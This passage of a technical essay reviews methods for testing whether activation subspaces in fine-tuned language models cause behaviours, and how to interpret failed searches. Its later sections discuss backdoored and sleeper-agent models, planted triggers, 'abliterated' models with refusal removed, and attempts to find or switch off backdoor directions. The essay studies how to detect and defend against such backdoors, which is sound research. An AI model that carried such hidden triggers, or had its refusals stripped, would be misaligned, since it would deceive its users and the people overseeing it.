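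An auditor who has the base model and the proposed training data, but no fine-tuned model, falls between the two claims. Gradients on that data take little compute. The 15% figure suggests that they are a poor guide to the final weights, but they may be a better guide to the activations, because a network's later layers can turn different updates into similar activation differences. One experiment, on one model and one task, hints at this. A single gradient step on Qwen2.5-0.5B produced an activation shift that resembled an independently computed steering vector, though the resemblance disappeared when the step was ten times as large. A fuller test would compute the one-step shift for dozens of datasets before any training, then measure how much of each finished model's activation difference lies along it.

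## How to show that a subspace causes the behaviour

A subspace can contain most of the variance in a model's activations and still have no effect on what the model does. Later layers multiply activations by matrices, and if those matrices map a direction to zero, variation along that direction has no effect. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network of three hidden units. Given a number x, the network sets the units to (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. PCA on the hidden units finds a single component, (1, 0, 1), which explains all the variance. Half of that variance comes from the first unit, which doesn't affect the output. The second unit never varies, but changing it would affect the output more than changing either of the others.

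An investigator therefore can't tell from the variance which directions matter, and has to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

### Four interventions

As in the held-out basis test, let Q be the matrix whose columns are the subspace's basis directions. Multiplying an activation h by P = QQᵀ gives the part of it that lies in the subspace. If h′ is the activation from another input and v is a direction in the subspace, the four standard interventions replace h with:

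- remove: h − Ph
- keep only: Ph
- swap: h + P(h′ − h)
- add: h + αv, where α sets the strength

The table shows the effect of each intervention on each unit of the toy network. The input is 1, so the normal output is 1. The swap replaces the unit's value with its value from a run with input 5, and the addition raises the unit's value by 1.

| Unit | Share of variance | Remove | Keep only | Swap | Add |
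|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Third | 50% | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |

If removing a subspace stops a behaviour, the behaviour depended on something in that subspace for those inputs. The usual control removes random subspaces of equal dimension, but this is often too easy to pass. In a model of width 4,096, a random subspace of 73 dimensions contains on average 1.8% of an activation's squared length, while 73 principal components may contain most of it. Removing the principal components would then do more damage whatever they represent. A second control should therefore change the activation by the same length in a random direction, and a third should measure performance on unrelated tasks. Removal also sets the activation's component in the subspace to zero, which may be an unusual value. If activations normally lie between 9 and 11 along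 some direction, setting that value to its average disturbs the model less than setting it to zero.

If removing the subspace doesn't change the behaviour, the model may still use the subspace, because another part of the activation may carry the same information. This was the case for LoRA adapters on ordinary tasks, where keeping only the mean shift preserved most of the gain, and so did keeping only the rest.

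Keeping only the subspace tests whether it is sufficient. Applied to a whole activation, this is a harsh test, since it also deletes the topic, the grammar and everything else the model needs to write a sentence. For a fine-tuned model, it makes more sense to keep only part of the change:

h_base + P(h_fine-tuned − h_base)

The natural controls are the part of the change outside the subspace and the part inside a random subspace of equal dimension.

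A swap needs two inputs that differ in the concept and as little else as possible. If the output changes to match that of the input that supplied the inserted values, the subspace can carry the difference between the two inputs. Swapping has the advantage that the inserted values occur naturally, although their combination with the rest of the activation may not. Random subspaces and subspaces from unrelated tasks are useful controls. Another is a swap between two inputs with the same value of the concept, which should leave the output unchanged.

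Adding a direction is the weakest of the four tests, because a pass shows only that the later layers can turn the direction into the behaviour. The toy network's second unit would also pass, although the network never uses it. The controls are random vectors of equal length and vectors for unrelated concepts. The investigator should also check that the output remains coherent, because adding a large enough vector in any direction changes what a model writes.

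### A worked template from prompting

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, used several of these interventions together. Their experiment concerns prompting and not fine-tuning. The weights never change, and the "concept" is a relation, such as country to capital, that Llama-3-8B infers from twelve examples in its prompt. They used 34 relations, with 90 held-out questions for each, and proceeded as follows:

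1. Write a clean prompt, whose examples all follow one relation, and a corrupted one of the same format and length, for instance with the answers shuffled.
2. Find the layers at which replacing the whole activation at the last token repairs the corrupted run. The effect was near zero up to layer 14 and rose steeply after layer 21. They chose layer 30 of 32.
3. Compute the covariance between the activations and vectors representing the correct answers, and keep the fewest directions that account for 98% of its squared strength. This gave 73 of 4,096 dimensions.
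4. Replace only that part of the activation, then only the rest.

They scored each replacement by its recovery, the share of the lost accuracy that it restored:

| Content replaced | Accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 0% |
| All 4,096 dimensions | 65.5% | 98% |
| The 73-dimensional subspace | 60.5% | 79% |
| The other 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% | 0% |
| None, clean prompt | 66.0% | 100% |

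Replacing the other 4,023 dimensions recovers 0%, so the amount of activation replaced doesn't explain the 79% recovered by replacing the subspace. It also means that the other dimensions hold no second copy that works without the subspace. They still contribute something, because replacing everything recovers 19 percentage points more than replacing the subspace alone.

In a second experiment, Tang and colleagues took an entity that appears in two relations and inserted the subspace content from one relation while the model was answering about the other. The model switched to the inserted relation's answer in 58.8% of cases. The rate was 2.5% with no intervention, 2.3% with a random subspace of equal dimension, and 3.3% with a subspace from an unrelated task.

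They also added noise of equal length inside the subspace, outside it, and across all dimensions. Noise about twice as long as the activation reduced accuracy to little more than 20% inside the subspace, and to roughly two thirds in the other two cases. The noise did not have the same number of dimensions in each case, so noise confined to 73 random dimensions would have been a fairer control.

A more serious problem is that the subspace may hold the answer rather than the relation. The vectors in step 3 are the ones the model uses to score the first token of each correct answer, and layer 30 is close to the output, so inserting this content might just insert the word "Paris". The controls don't exclude this, because neither a random subspace nor one from an unrelated task would contain the right words. A different test could use two prompts with the same relation, one about France and one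 about Japan, and insert the Japan content into the France prompt. The model should still answer "Paris" if the subspace holds the relation, but switch to "Tokyo" if it holds the answer.

The experiment also does not support the shared-subspace claim, although 73 dimensions is a small part of 4,096. The 34 relations occupy about two dimensions each, so there are more dimensions than concepts.

In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study models that infer a word from its description. They find the subspace by looking for structure shared by the activations of the middle and late layers, rather than by fitting it to the answers' output vectors. They then remove the subspace, keep only the subspace, and swap its content, using random bases of equal dimension as the control, and conclude that the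 predictions depend on it. They also test whether the arrangement of concepts inside the subspace carries over between prompts. They take the shift between two concepts under one set of examples, rotate it into the subspace found under another set, and add it there. They compute the rotation from other concepts, so it can't simply contain the answer. The same procedure could test whether two fine-tuned models with different subspaces have the same structure inside them.

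To apply the template to fine-tuning, an investigator would give both models the same inputs, with the fine-tuned model in place of the clean prompt and the base model in place of the corrupted one. Recovery is then the fraction of the gain from fine-tuning that the intervention reproduces. Inserting content from each model into the other is worthwhile because fine-tuning may have changed the later layers too. The backtracking direction, for example, affected the reasoning model but not the base model.

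### Removing directions during training

The interventions so far test a model after training. Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning, a 2025 method, tests whether training needs certain directions to produce a trait. Its developers looked for directions with PCA and with SAEs, using only the training data or the fine-tuned model's responses to generic prompts. They interpreted the directions, picked those that seemed to represent unwanted concepts, such as crime, violence or secrets, and removed them from the activations throughout a new training run.

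When models were fine-tuned on the insecure-code data that causes emergent misalignment, removing selected directions during training cut misaligned answers about tenfold, while the models still learned to write insecure code. With directions from PCA, the reduction was 18-fold for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and sixfold for Mistral Small 24B. Slower learning does not explain the reduction, because models trained on fewer examples were much more misaligned at the same level of insecure code. Directions chosen by interpretation also worked better than random directions or the strongest ones.

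Removing directions during training is a harder test than removing them afterwards, because a finished model can't adapt to the loss, whereas gradient descent can build the trait from other directions if they work equally well. Here it mostly didn't, which is evidence against the idea that any direction would do. The remaining misalignment may mean that training partly rebuilt the trait from other directions, or that the removed directions covered only part of the concept.

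The code score and the misalignment score come from different tests, so the result is also more selective than the one from the experiment where keeping a persona subspace out of training prevented both the bad advice and the misalignment. The result supports the recoverability claim only if the same directions can be chosen from the base model without the training data.

The method also worked on some multiple-choice tasks whose training data contained a misleading pattern, such as a link between gender and profession. In some cases, it raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% on tests where the pattern was reversed. It failed on a task that mixed questions about subject–verb agreement with questions about pronouns, where no direction could be isolated for either. This failure is better evidence about the search for directions than about whether training needed them.

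### Dormant pathways

An intervention can succeed through a route that the model never uses. In the toy network, consider the direction (1, 1, 0), which combines the ignored first unit with the inactive second one. For an input of 1, the hidden units are (1, 0, 1), and the part along this direction is (0.5, 0.5, 0). Removing that part leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), which gives an output of 0. Keeping only that part gives 1. Replacing it with the corresponding part from an input of 5 gives 5, and adding the direction raises the output. The direction therefore passes all four tests, as the third unit does, although only the third unit carries the signal.

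The swap changes the output because it acts along the sum of the two units' directions, so a difference in the first unit becomes a change in the second. The first unit differs between the two inputs but doesn't affect the output, and Makelov and colleagues call its direction disconnected. The second affects the output but is the same for both inputs, and they call its direction dormant.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier work had traced how the model does this and found no important role for the neurons in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless searched those neurons with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a subspace where swapping the content changes the output as intended.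 They ran the same search on the residual stream after layer 8. The figures show how much of the right name's lead over the wrong name, in the model's scores, each swap removed. Above 100%, the wrong name scores higher on average.

| Content swapped | Neurons in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 47% | 141% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |
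| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |

Swapping one direction in the neurons had a large effect, but most of it vanished when the part of the direction that cannot influence the output was removed. Swapping all the neurons' activations did not have the intended effect. In the residual stream, all three swaps worked. Any claim about a causal subspace should include these comparisons, which take little compute. At least three quarters of the dimensions in the neuron space cannot influence the output, which makes such misleading directions easy to find there. Makelov and colleagues even found a more effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. They recommend searching in the residual stream, which later layers read directly.

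Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their searches. The definition does depend on a choice of units. Makelov and colleagues point out that (1, 1, 0) can take over the role of the third unit if the toy network's hidden layer is rotated. Makelov and colleagues' case rests on the reasonable assumption that a layer's neurons and the residual stream can be treated as separate parts of the mechanism.

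Experiments can partly answer how often interventions succeed for the wrong reason. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural distribution, where they can trigger hidden pathways. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) built such pathways into four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so switching them off showed exactly which interventions had relied on them.

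On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common measures of how far an altered activation lies from natural ones did worse than guessing at identifying the successful interventions that relied on a planted pathway. The altered activations in these cases were, if anything, closer to natural ones than those in genuine successes. A test on the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen recorded the range of each later neuron during ordinary runs with the same output, repeated the intervention with every neuron held within its range, and measured how much of the effect on the decision disappeared. This identified most of the successes that relied on the planted pathway when the pathway pushed single neurons out of range, but it was unreliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

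Searches by gradient descent were especially prone to the problem. When Liu and Chen ran DAS on models with planted pathways of the more visible kinds, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task came mainly from those pathways. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia, but the share was about 30% in one setting with Qwen2.5-7B, where they had excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal. The problem thus seems uncommon in ordinary use, but likely when someone keeps searching after excluding the obvious candidates. For a fine-tuned model, the natural ranges should come from that model and not from its base, since the question is what the fine-tuned model does by itself.

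### Maps that are too flexible

DAS rotates the activation and then swaps some of the rotated coordinates, so it can find only linear subspaces. Some concepts are not linear, and curved maps could capture them, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, at each layer, every possible output has some activation that produces it.

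In the proof, if every input produces a distinct activation, a flexible enough map can recover the input from the activation, compute whatever intermediate value the algorithm uses, and select an activation that leads to the required output. The map then performs the computation that the investigator attributes to the network.

The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. On the same name-completion task, Sutter and colleagues tried to match Pythia models to an algorithm that tracks the order of the two names. With a non-linear map, swaps produced the predicted output 100% of the time, even in untrained models with random weights. Linear maps came close to 100% only in the fully trained model, and their success rose with the model's accuracy.

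The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that one can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues did measure success on held-out examples, but these came from the same narrow task. Researchers should also run every search on a network that can't have the concept. For a concept learned in fine-tuning, this can be the base model or a model fine-tuned on shuffled answers. If the search succeeds there too, the concept came from the map. Restricting the search to linear maps also helps, but only if the network processes directions roughly linearly.

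### Hewitt's two counterexamples

Hewitt tested that condition with steering vectors in ordinary language models. In the first experiment, gradient descent found a single vector v and four strengths, α₁ to α₄, one for each of four tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment. Adding αᵢv steers the model towards task i and none of the others. If the strength of a concept only scaled its direction, a larger multiple of v would produce more of the same behaviour, not a different one.

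In the second experiment, Hewitt trained a vector v₁ that steers towards one task and a vector v₂ that steers towards another. Their sum, v₁ + v₂, steers towards a third, unrelated task. If concepts combined by addition, the sum should have produced both original behaviours.

Ordinary thresholds are enough to produce such effects. Suppose that a later layer responds to the strength s of a direction by computing

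A = max(0, s) − 2 max(0, s − 1) + max(0, s − 2)

Behaviour A is 1 at strength s = 1 and 0 for s ≥ 2. If a second behaviour B follows the same formula with s − 2 in place of s, a strength of 1 produces only A and a strength of 3 produces only B. Similarly, a neuron that responds only when two directions are both strong can produce a behaviour that neither direction produces alone.

An obvious objection is that these vectors are unnatural, because Hewitt used gradient descent to find vectors with strange properties and it could adjust thousands of numbers in each one. Hewitt replies that we have no reason to consider SAE directions or differences between average activations more natural. Averages in high-dimensional spaces are odd too, and vectors trained by gradient descent steer better, with fewer side effects. Anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define naturalness in a way that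 excludes the counterexamples. Hewitt accepts that this may be possible.

Part of this reply is weak, because better steering doesn't show that the model itself uses a vector, and Liu and Chen's results suggest that optimised interventions are more likely than others to rely on unused pathways. One can also give the definition that Hewitt asks for, by calling a vector natural at a given strength if the model's activations on ordinary inputs reach that strength along it and the later neurons stay within their usual ranges when an investigator adds it. This would be straightforward to measure for α₁ to α₄. If ordinary activations reach only the smallest of the four, the first counterexample would concern activations that don't occur on ordinary inputs.

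For fine-tuning, though, the objection is much weaker. The shift adapters of Gröger and colleagues are also vectors trained by gradient descent, and in a model fine-tuned this way the vector is the learned concept. Averaging the adapters of different behaviours gave a score below the base model's, so addition can also fail for vectors that weren't designed to be unusual. Hewitt's vectors still have an unusual training objective, because ordinary fine-tuning never trains one direction to serve four purposes. The experiments therefore show that such vectors can exist, but not that fine-tuning tends to produce them. Hewitt claims only that safety work shouldn't rely on linearity, not that every direction behaves this way.

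The first counterexample also reveals a gap in the shared-subspace claim. If four fine-tunes shifted a model's activations by α₁v to α₄v, PCA would find one dimension for four concepts, which would look ideal. But the concepts would be multiples of one direction, not mixtures of several, and an auditor could not give that direction a single meaning. To detect this, an investigator should add each basis direction at several strengths, add directions in pairs, and check whether the behaviour changes in degree or in kind.

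### Completeness and purity

A subspace may pass every intervention test and still cover only part of a concept, or include parts of others. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAxBench*, measure both problems by sampling. They find a subspace for a concept such as animals, draw random points from it, move the model's activation towards each point and read what the model writes. Exclusivity, which corresponds to precision, is high if the texts mention animals. Completeness, which corresponds to recall, is high if they mention many kinds of animal rather than just a few mammals. *Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces* also evaluates the precision and recall of recovered concept spaces.

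One study compared ten methods on six concepts and four models, with some categories or members of each concept held out. Subspaces with an offset, which pass through the concept's average activation instead of through zero, did best. On Gemma-3-1B, the best offset subspace method scored 1.59 out of 2 on a combined measure of relevance, fluency, instruction-following and diversity, while the best single direction scored 1.04. Random points scattered in all directions around the average, with no subspace, scored 1.39. This means the location of the points mattered at least as much as the directions in that model, but random scatter did much worse in the other three. None of the methods consistently beat asking the model to mention the concept.

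The offset may help partly because it keeps the activation near the region where all activations lie, whatever the concept. Appapogu and colleagues partly replace the activation with the sampled point, so points centred on zero move it away from that region. Using the average activation over unrelated text as the offset would separate this effect from information about the concept. Even so, their result is another reason to keep the average that PCA subtracts.

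Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, use simple classifiers instead of interventions. They define four measures:

| Measure | Input to the classifier | What it predicts | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | The part inside the subspace | The concept | As accurate as with the whole activation |
| Leakage | The part outside | The concept | No better than always guessing the most common class |
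| Purity | The part inside | Another concept | No better than always guessing the most common class |
| Interference | The part outside | Another concept | As accurate as with the whole activation |

They tested subspaces for gender and for 28 professions in BERT, an older language model. Two methods found gender subspaces with perfect retention, but one left a great deal of information about gender outside its subspace and the other left almost none. So several subspaces can each hold the whole concept, and a search may find only one of them. This is another reason a removal can fail even though the subspace is real.

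Purity and interference can also depend on which concept's subspace is examined. The one-dimensional gender subspace held little information about professions, but the profession subspace held some information about gender. An investigator studying two learned concepts should therefore measure purity and interference for both subspaces.

The subspace must also be tested on data that was not used to fit it. Naowarat and colleagues found the subspace on one set, trained the classifiers on a second and tested them on a third. A method mathematically guaranteed not to leak on the data used to fit it leaked substantially on new data. In a speech model, a subspace that distinguished 40 speakers worked poorly for 40 others. Fitting it to 1,172 speakers helped only a little when it was kept at 40 dimensions. Adding dimensions helped steadily, but the subspace then also picked up information about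 speech sounds. Similarly, a basis fitted to a few dozen learned concepts could miss new ones, and adding dimensions to capture them could bring in unrelated content.

These four measures test only what one can read from a subspace, so they complement the interventions, which test what the model uses. A classifier trained to tell the fine-tuned model's activations from the base model's will probably succeed outside almost any subspace, because fine-tuning also changes the model's style and answer format. Comparing the fine-tuned model instead with one trained on a neutral version of the same data would give a fairer estimate of leakage.

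## How to read a failed search

A search for a shared subspace fails when its directions capture no more of a new concept than a matched null does, or when adding and removing them leaves the behaviour unchanged. This result applies only to the method, fine-tuned models, layers and tokens tested. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) therefore uses "not established" as the strongest verdict for a negative result. The concept could still lie in another subspace, be encoded non-linearly, or act through parts of the model that the experiment did not examine.

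A failed search counts against the shared-basis view if the search had high power, meaning that it would probably have found a subspace had there been one. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) explains the philosopher Deborah Mayo's similar point about successes, that a claim gains credibility by passing a test that would probably have exposed a flaw.

The meaning of a failed search also depends on which claim it tested. A failed search confined to the base model is evidence only against the recoverability claim, and the safety result of Ponkshe and colleagues is evidence mainly against large subspaces.

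### Causes that have nothing to do with geometry

*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) describes two mundane ways to get a misleading result. In Altaf's first runs, a 16-bit number format rounded away small changes during training, so 77–98% of the weights never changed and the measured "update" was an artefact. The other way is to compare a model with the wrong base. The published instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B had a cosine similarity of 0.00 with the main published version of its supposed base. It appears to have been trained from a different checkpoint, with which its similarity was 0.995. The difference between the unrelated pair still had a spectrum like that of an ordinary fine-tuning update, so the spectrum did not reveal the error.

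The choice of measure can also hide a concentrated change. Altaf counted the singular values above 1% of the largest in an instruction-tuning update of Qwen2.5-0.5B. By this count, the update seemed to use 97% of the available directions, close to the 99.6% for pure noise. But its stable rank was 4.5 times lower than that of noise. The update has a few strong directions and many weak ones, and the weak ones make up most of the count.

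Finally, the behaviour has to be present when the test begins. *LLM Forensics* (2026) removes SAE features to study backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger in the prompt. It counts a removal only if the backdoor still fires at least half the time when the SAE reconstructs the activations with every feature in place. Otherwise, the SAE's reconstruction errors could be mistaken for the effect of the removal.

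### Seven explanations and how to separate them

Once these causes are out of the way, seven explanations remain. In the first six, a compact subspace may still exist.

| Explanation | Sign | Test that separates it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few fine-tuned models | The basis captures more of held-out concepts with each added fine-tune, and the gain exceeds the matched null's | Double the number of fine-tunes and repeat the search |
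| Wrong layer or token | Results differ sharply between neighbouring layers or tokens | Swap the whole activation at each position, then search where the swap changes the behaviour |
| Curved or circular shape | Two or more components matter about equally, and the points form a ring or an arc | Fit the curve on some inputs, then predict and swap positions on others |
| Strength that depends on the input | The mean difference is small, but PCA without subtracting the mean finds one strong component | Compare steering at a fixed strength with steering at a strength computed from the activation |
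| Subspace that moves during training | Each checkpoint has a compact basis, but the bases overlap little | Fit and test the basis at one checkpoint, then test it at the others |
| Concept defined too broadly | Different subsets of the test questions give different directions, or the direction matches a simpler concept | Split the concept into narrow behaviours and search for each |
| No compact subspace | The behaviour returns gradually as the basis grows, with no size at which it levels off early | Show that the whole activation difference restores the behaviour, that small bases do not, and that the same search finds a planted subspace |

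A search can miss a low-dimensional subspace because it uses too few fine-tunes. Suppose learned concepts are random mixtures of 20 directions, and the investigator has ten fine-tunes. These span only ten of the 20 dimensions, so on average they capture half of a new concept, and a search with an 80% threshold fails. With 20 fine-tunes it would succeed. If each concept instead had an independent direction in a model of width 4,096, going from ten fine-tunes to 20 would raise the captured share only from 0.2% to 0.5%. The change in the captured share as fine-tunes are added is therefore more informative than the share at any one number of fine-tunes.

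Noise makes the shortage of tasks worse, and the error bound for subspace estimates shrinks only as the inverse square root of the number of tasks. Subedi, Shen and Zhao (2026) ran PCA on BERT activations in *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* The estimated subspace deteriorated quickly once the width exceeded roughly ten times the number of examples, though the exact point depends on the spectrum. At width 4,096, that ratio is reached at about 410 examples. An investigator can easily collect that many prompts for one fine-tune, but running that many fine-tunes is expensive.

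The right layer to search can depend on details of the behaviour. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026), a single direction modulated the backdoor in each image classifier. When the trigger was a fixed pattern, steering every token worked best in the earliest layers. When the trigger varied from image to image, a single fixed vector was not enough in early layers, because the model had to detect different features in different parts of the image. An investigator who tested only early layers might have concluded that the second kind of backdoor had no direction.

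A search can also fail because it looks for the wrong direction at the right layer. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon-8B, a model that switches from English to French when given a nine-token Latin phrase, a trigger its developers planted during pre-training. In the middle layers, the trigger's signal lies at right angles to the direction for ordinary French, so a search for the French direction there would miss it.

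A search for a single direction fails when the activation differences lie on a circle. For example, the four differences (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) have a mean of zero, and each principal component explains half of their variance. Removing the first coordinate leaves two of the four points unchanged. But Hewitt notes that rings can still be read out linearly, so a search that allows two dimensions should find this one.

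As a model's weights drift during training, a behaviour can stop depending on the weights that once controlled it. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) wrote a steering direction into a model's weights, for instance to stop it refusing requests, and then fine-tuned the model. The original behaviour partly returned, but across 20 runs the fine-tuning cancelled at most 0.79% of the edit and 0.09% on average. A search for signs that the edit had been reversed would have found almost nothing, even in the run where the behaviour recovered most.

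*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) gives an example of a badly defined concept. It estimates a backdoor direction from 100 prompts, each with and without the trigger. When the backdoor makes the model refuse, only the triggered prompts get refusals, so the contrast largely measures refusal. In a Qwen model, the direction had an overlap of 0.73 with the refusal subspace. An investigator who removed this direction could damage ordinary refusals and wrongly conclude that the backdoor has no direction of its own.

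### Planting a known subspace

A positive control tests whether a method finds an answer that is already known. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows why a failure is hard to interpret without one. It removed SAE features from two small Pythia models and measured whether this harmed predictions of each feature's supposed concept more than other predictions. Removal had this effect for 45% of the features, compared with 0.5% of matched controls.

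To interpret the other 55%, the researchers ran the test on directions they had built to influence the concept. It detected 79% and 100% of these at two layers of the smaller model, but 55% and 7% at two layers of the larger one. In the larger model, removing the built directions often had the wrong relative effect, so they may have been poor controls. Whether the test or the controls were at fault, a failed removal in that model is weak evidence that a direction doesn't influence the concept. The results also depended on the type of intervention, as activating features where they are normally inactive supported 65% of them.

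For learned concepts, the planted subspace should come from fine-tuning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a way to do this. A model trained on text from a steered copy of itself learned the steering vector for every trait in the experiment, even when the trait did not visibly carry over. Its later activations shifted in much the same direction as the steered copy's, by comparison with copies steered by a random vector or by another trait's vector. An investigator could build a control from this:

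1. Take steering vectors for five unrelated traits and mix them at random into 40 new vectors.
2. Steer a copy of the base model with each mixture and collect its answers to ordinary prompts.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on each set of answers.
4. Check that each fine-tuned model's activations shift towards its own planted vector more than towards the others.
5. Have someone who doesn't know the five vectors run the search exactly as on real concepts.
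6. Repeat with other sets of five, and with 40 vectors that have no common basis.

The search's success rate on the sets of five is an estimate of its power, and its success rate on the unrelated vectors is an estimate of its false-alarm rate. The fourth step is necessary because planting can fail when there is too little data. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) treats recovering a known vector as a noisy inverse problem. Some of the noise comes from training on single tokens sampled from the steered model's probabilities, and training on the full probabilities removes that part. The paper also rescales each recovered vector to the original's length before testing it, so that a weak copy isn't mistaken for a vector in the wrong direction.

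Ye and Cui (2026), in *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, planted concepts more directly. They trained Phi-3-Mini to mark five topics, such as dogs and programming, in 16 of its 3,072 dimensions. Overwriting those dimensions changed what the model wrote about, so a search method should find them. The marks were reliable from layer 5 onward but less so in earlier layers, so the model can also test layer choice. Copies of the information also remained in other dimensions. Classifiers without access to the 16 marked dimensions identified the topics with 72% accuracy on average, compared with 82% for classifiers given the original model's full activations. A method that rejects a subspace whenever information remains outside it would therefore reject one that does control the output.

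Ye and Cui's training explicitly rewarded a fixed location, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't do, so their model is probably an easy case. Testing a search on easy cases overstates its power. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out a backdoor's trigger, such as "the year is 2028", from the behaviour it sets off. Their methods succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. The planted shifts should therefore be no larger than those of real fine-tunes, and the investigator should report the detection rate for weaker shifts.

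### What three failures are worth

Suppose an investigator considers it equally likely that a compact shared subspace exists and that it doesn't. Let p be the search's power and a its false-alarm rate, the probability of reporting a subspace when none exists. After n independent failures, the probability that a subspace exists is

(1 − p)ⁿ / [(1 − p)ⁿ + (1 − a)ⁿ]

If a search has 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, three independent searches would all fail with probability 0.2³ = 0.008 if a subspace existed and 0.95³ = 0.857 if it didn't. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the probability that a subspace exists after three failures is 0.008/(0.008 + 0.857), or about 1%. With 20% power, three failures would have probability 0.8³ = 0.512 if a subspace existed, and the probability that one exists would be about 37%.

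| Power | Subspace exists, after one failure | Subspace exists, after three failures |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | 1% |
| 50% | 34% | 13% |
| 20% | 46% | 37% |
| 7% | 49% | 48% |

With a method that has 20% power, it would take 27 independent failures to lower the probability that a subspace exists to 1%. The result also depends on the starting probability. Someone who began 90% confident that one exists would be 8% confident after three failures of the stronger method, but still 84% confident after three failures of the weaker one.

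When the search method's power is uncertain, repeated failures count less against the subspace, because they are also evidence that the power is low. If the power is equally likely to be 80% or 20%, three failures leave a 23% probability that the subspace exists, whereas using the average power of 50% would give 13%.

The formula assumes that runs fail independently, but repeated runs seldom do. Suppose the chosen layer is right in 85% of cases, and at the right layer each run detects the subspace 94% of the time. Each run still has a power of 80%. But if the layer is wrong, every run misses, so the chance that three runs all miss an existing subspace is about 15% instead of 1%. Trying another layer might reduce that chance, but changing the random seed won't.

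A repeated search should also use a different method to estimate the subspace. In Naowarat and colleagues' experiments, the leaks came mainly from classifier-based methods, while variance-based methods tended to capture information about other concepts. Three searches that use the same type of method could therefore share the same flaw.

The false-alarm rate affects the interpretation of successes far more than that of failures. Raising it from 5% to 30% lowers the probability after a single success from 94% to 73%, but only changes the probability after three failures from 1% to 2%, at 80% power. Investigators therefore need a realistic estimate of the false-alarm rate before they compare successes with failures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes running the same analysis on a network with random weights. Harder nulls are also useful. In Eftekharizadeh's strongest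 case, a direction for a misleading hint in the prompt had more effect than a random direction of matched geometry, but a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61–76% of that effect. Altaf found that training on text with its words in scrambled order gave the most concentrated updates, so concentration alone is not a sign of a learned concept.

### The attempt to switch off 16 backdoors

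More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the direction for refusal. Whoever did so could also have added a backdoor. Because of this risk, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to use steering to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to eight billion parameters in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026).

One study built a steering direction from six questions that Anthropic had used in probes for detecting sleeper agents, which are models that behave normally until a trigger appears. Steering along this direction worked no better than steering along random ones. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better.

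Failures in sixteen models may be little more informative than a failure in one, because all the attempts used the same six questions. If those questions define the wrong concept, the search fails in every model for the same reason. With a search power of 20% and a 50% prior probability that a controlling direction exists, sixteen independent failures would lower that probability to 6%. A single failure would lower it only to 46%, and sixteen failures with this shared cause would lower it little further.

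The better result with the trigger shows that steering along a single direction can influence these backdoors, which makes the last explanation in the table, no compact subspace, less likely. The layer may still have been wrong, since the best layer can differ between directions. But the evidence mostly favours the explanation that the concept was defined too broadly. Questions that are the same for every model contain nothing specific to one model's trigger, so the resulting direction may represent something general about deceptive models. Such a direction could be good for detecting a backdoor but useless for controlling it.

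One weakness of the trigger result is that a direction built from triggered prompts partly represents the trigger's text. Subtracting it may only keep the model from detecting the phrase, which would resemble deleting the phrase from the prompt and would leave the rest of the backdoor intact. A direction built from a harmless phrase in the same position would be a useful control. The result also doesn't support the recoverability claim because, as Harabor and colleagues point out, a user wouldn't know the trigger.

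### What to report

A report of a negative result should let readers estimate the search's power and see which explanations remain open. It should contain:

- The claim under test, including the largest subspace that would have counted as compact, and the layers, tokens and behaviours covered.
- Which choices the investigator fixed in advance. Eftekharizadeh chose sites and methods on separate data and analysed each test set once, so that a failure could not prompt a new method.
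- Checks that the base model is the right one, that rounding did not erase the update, and that the behaviour was present before the intervention.
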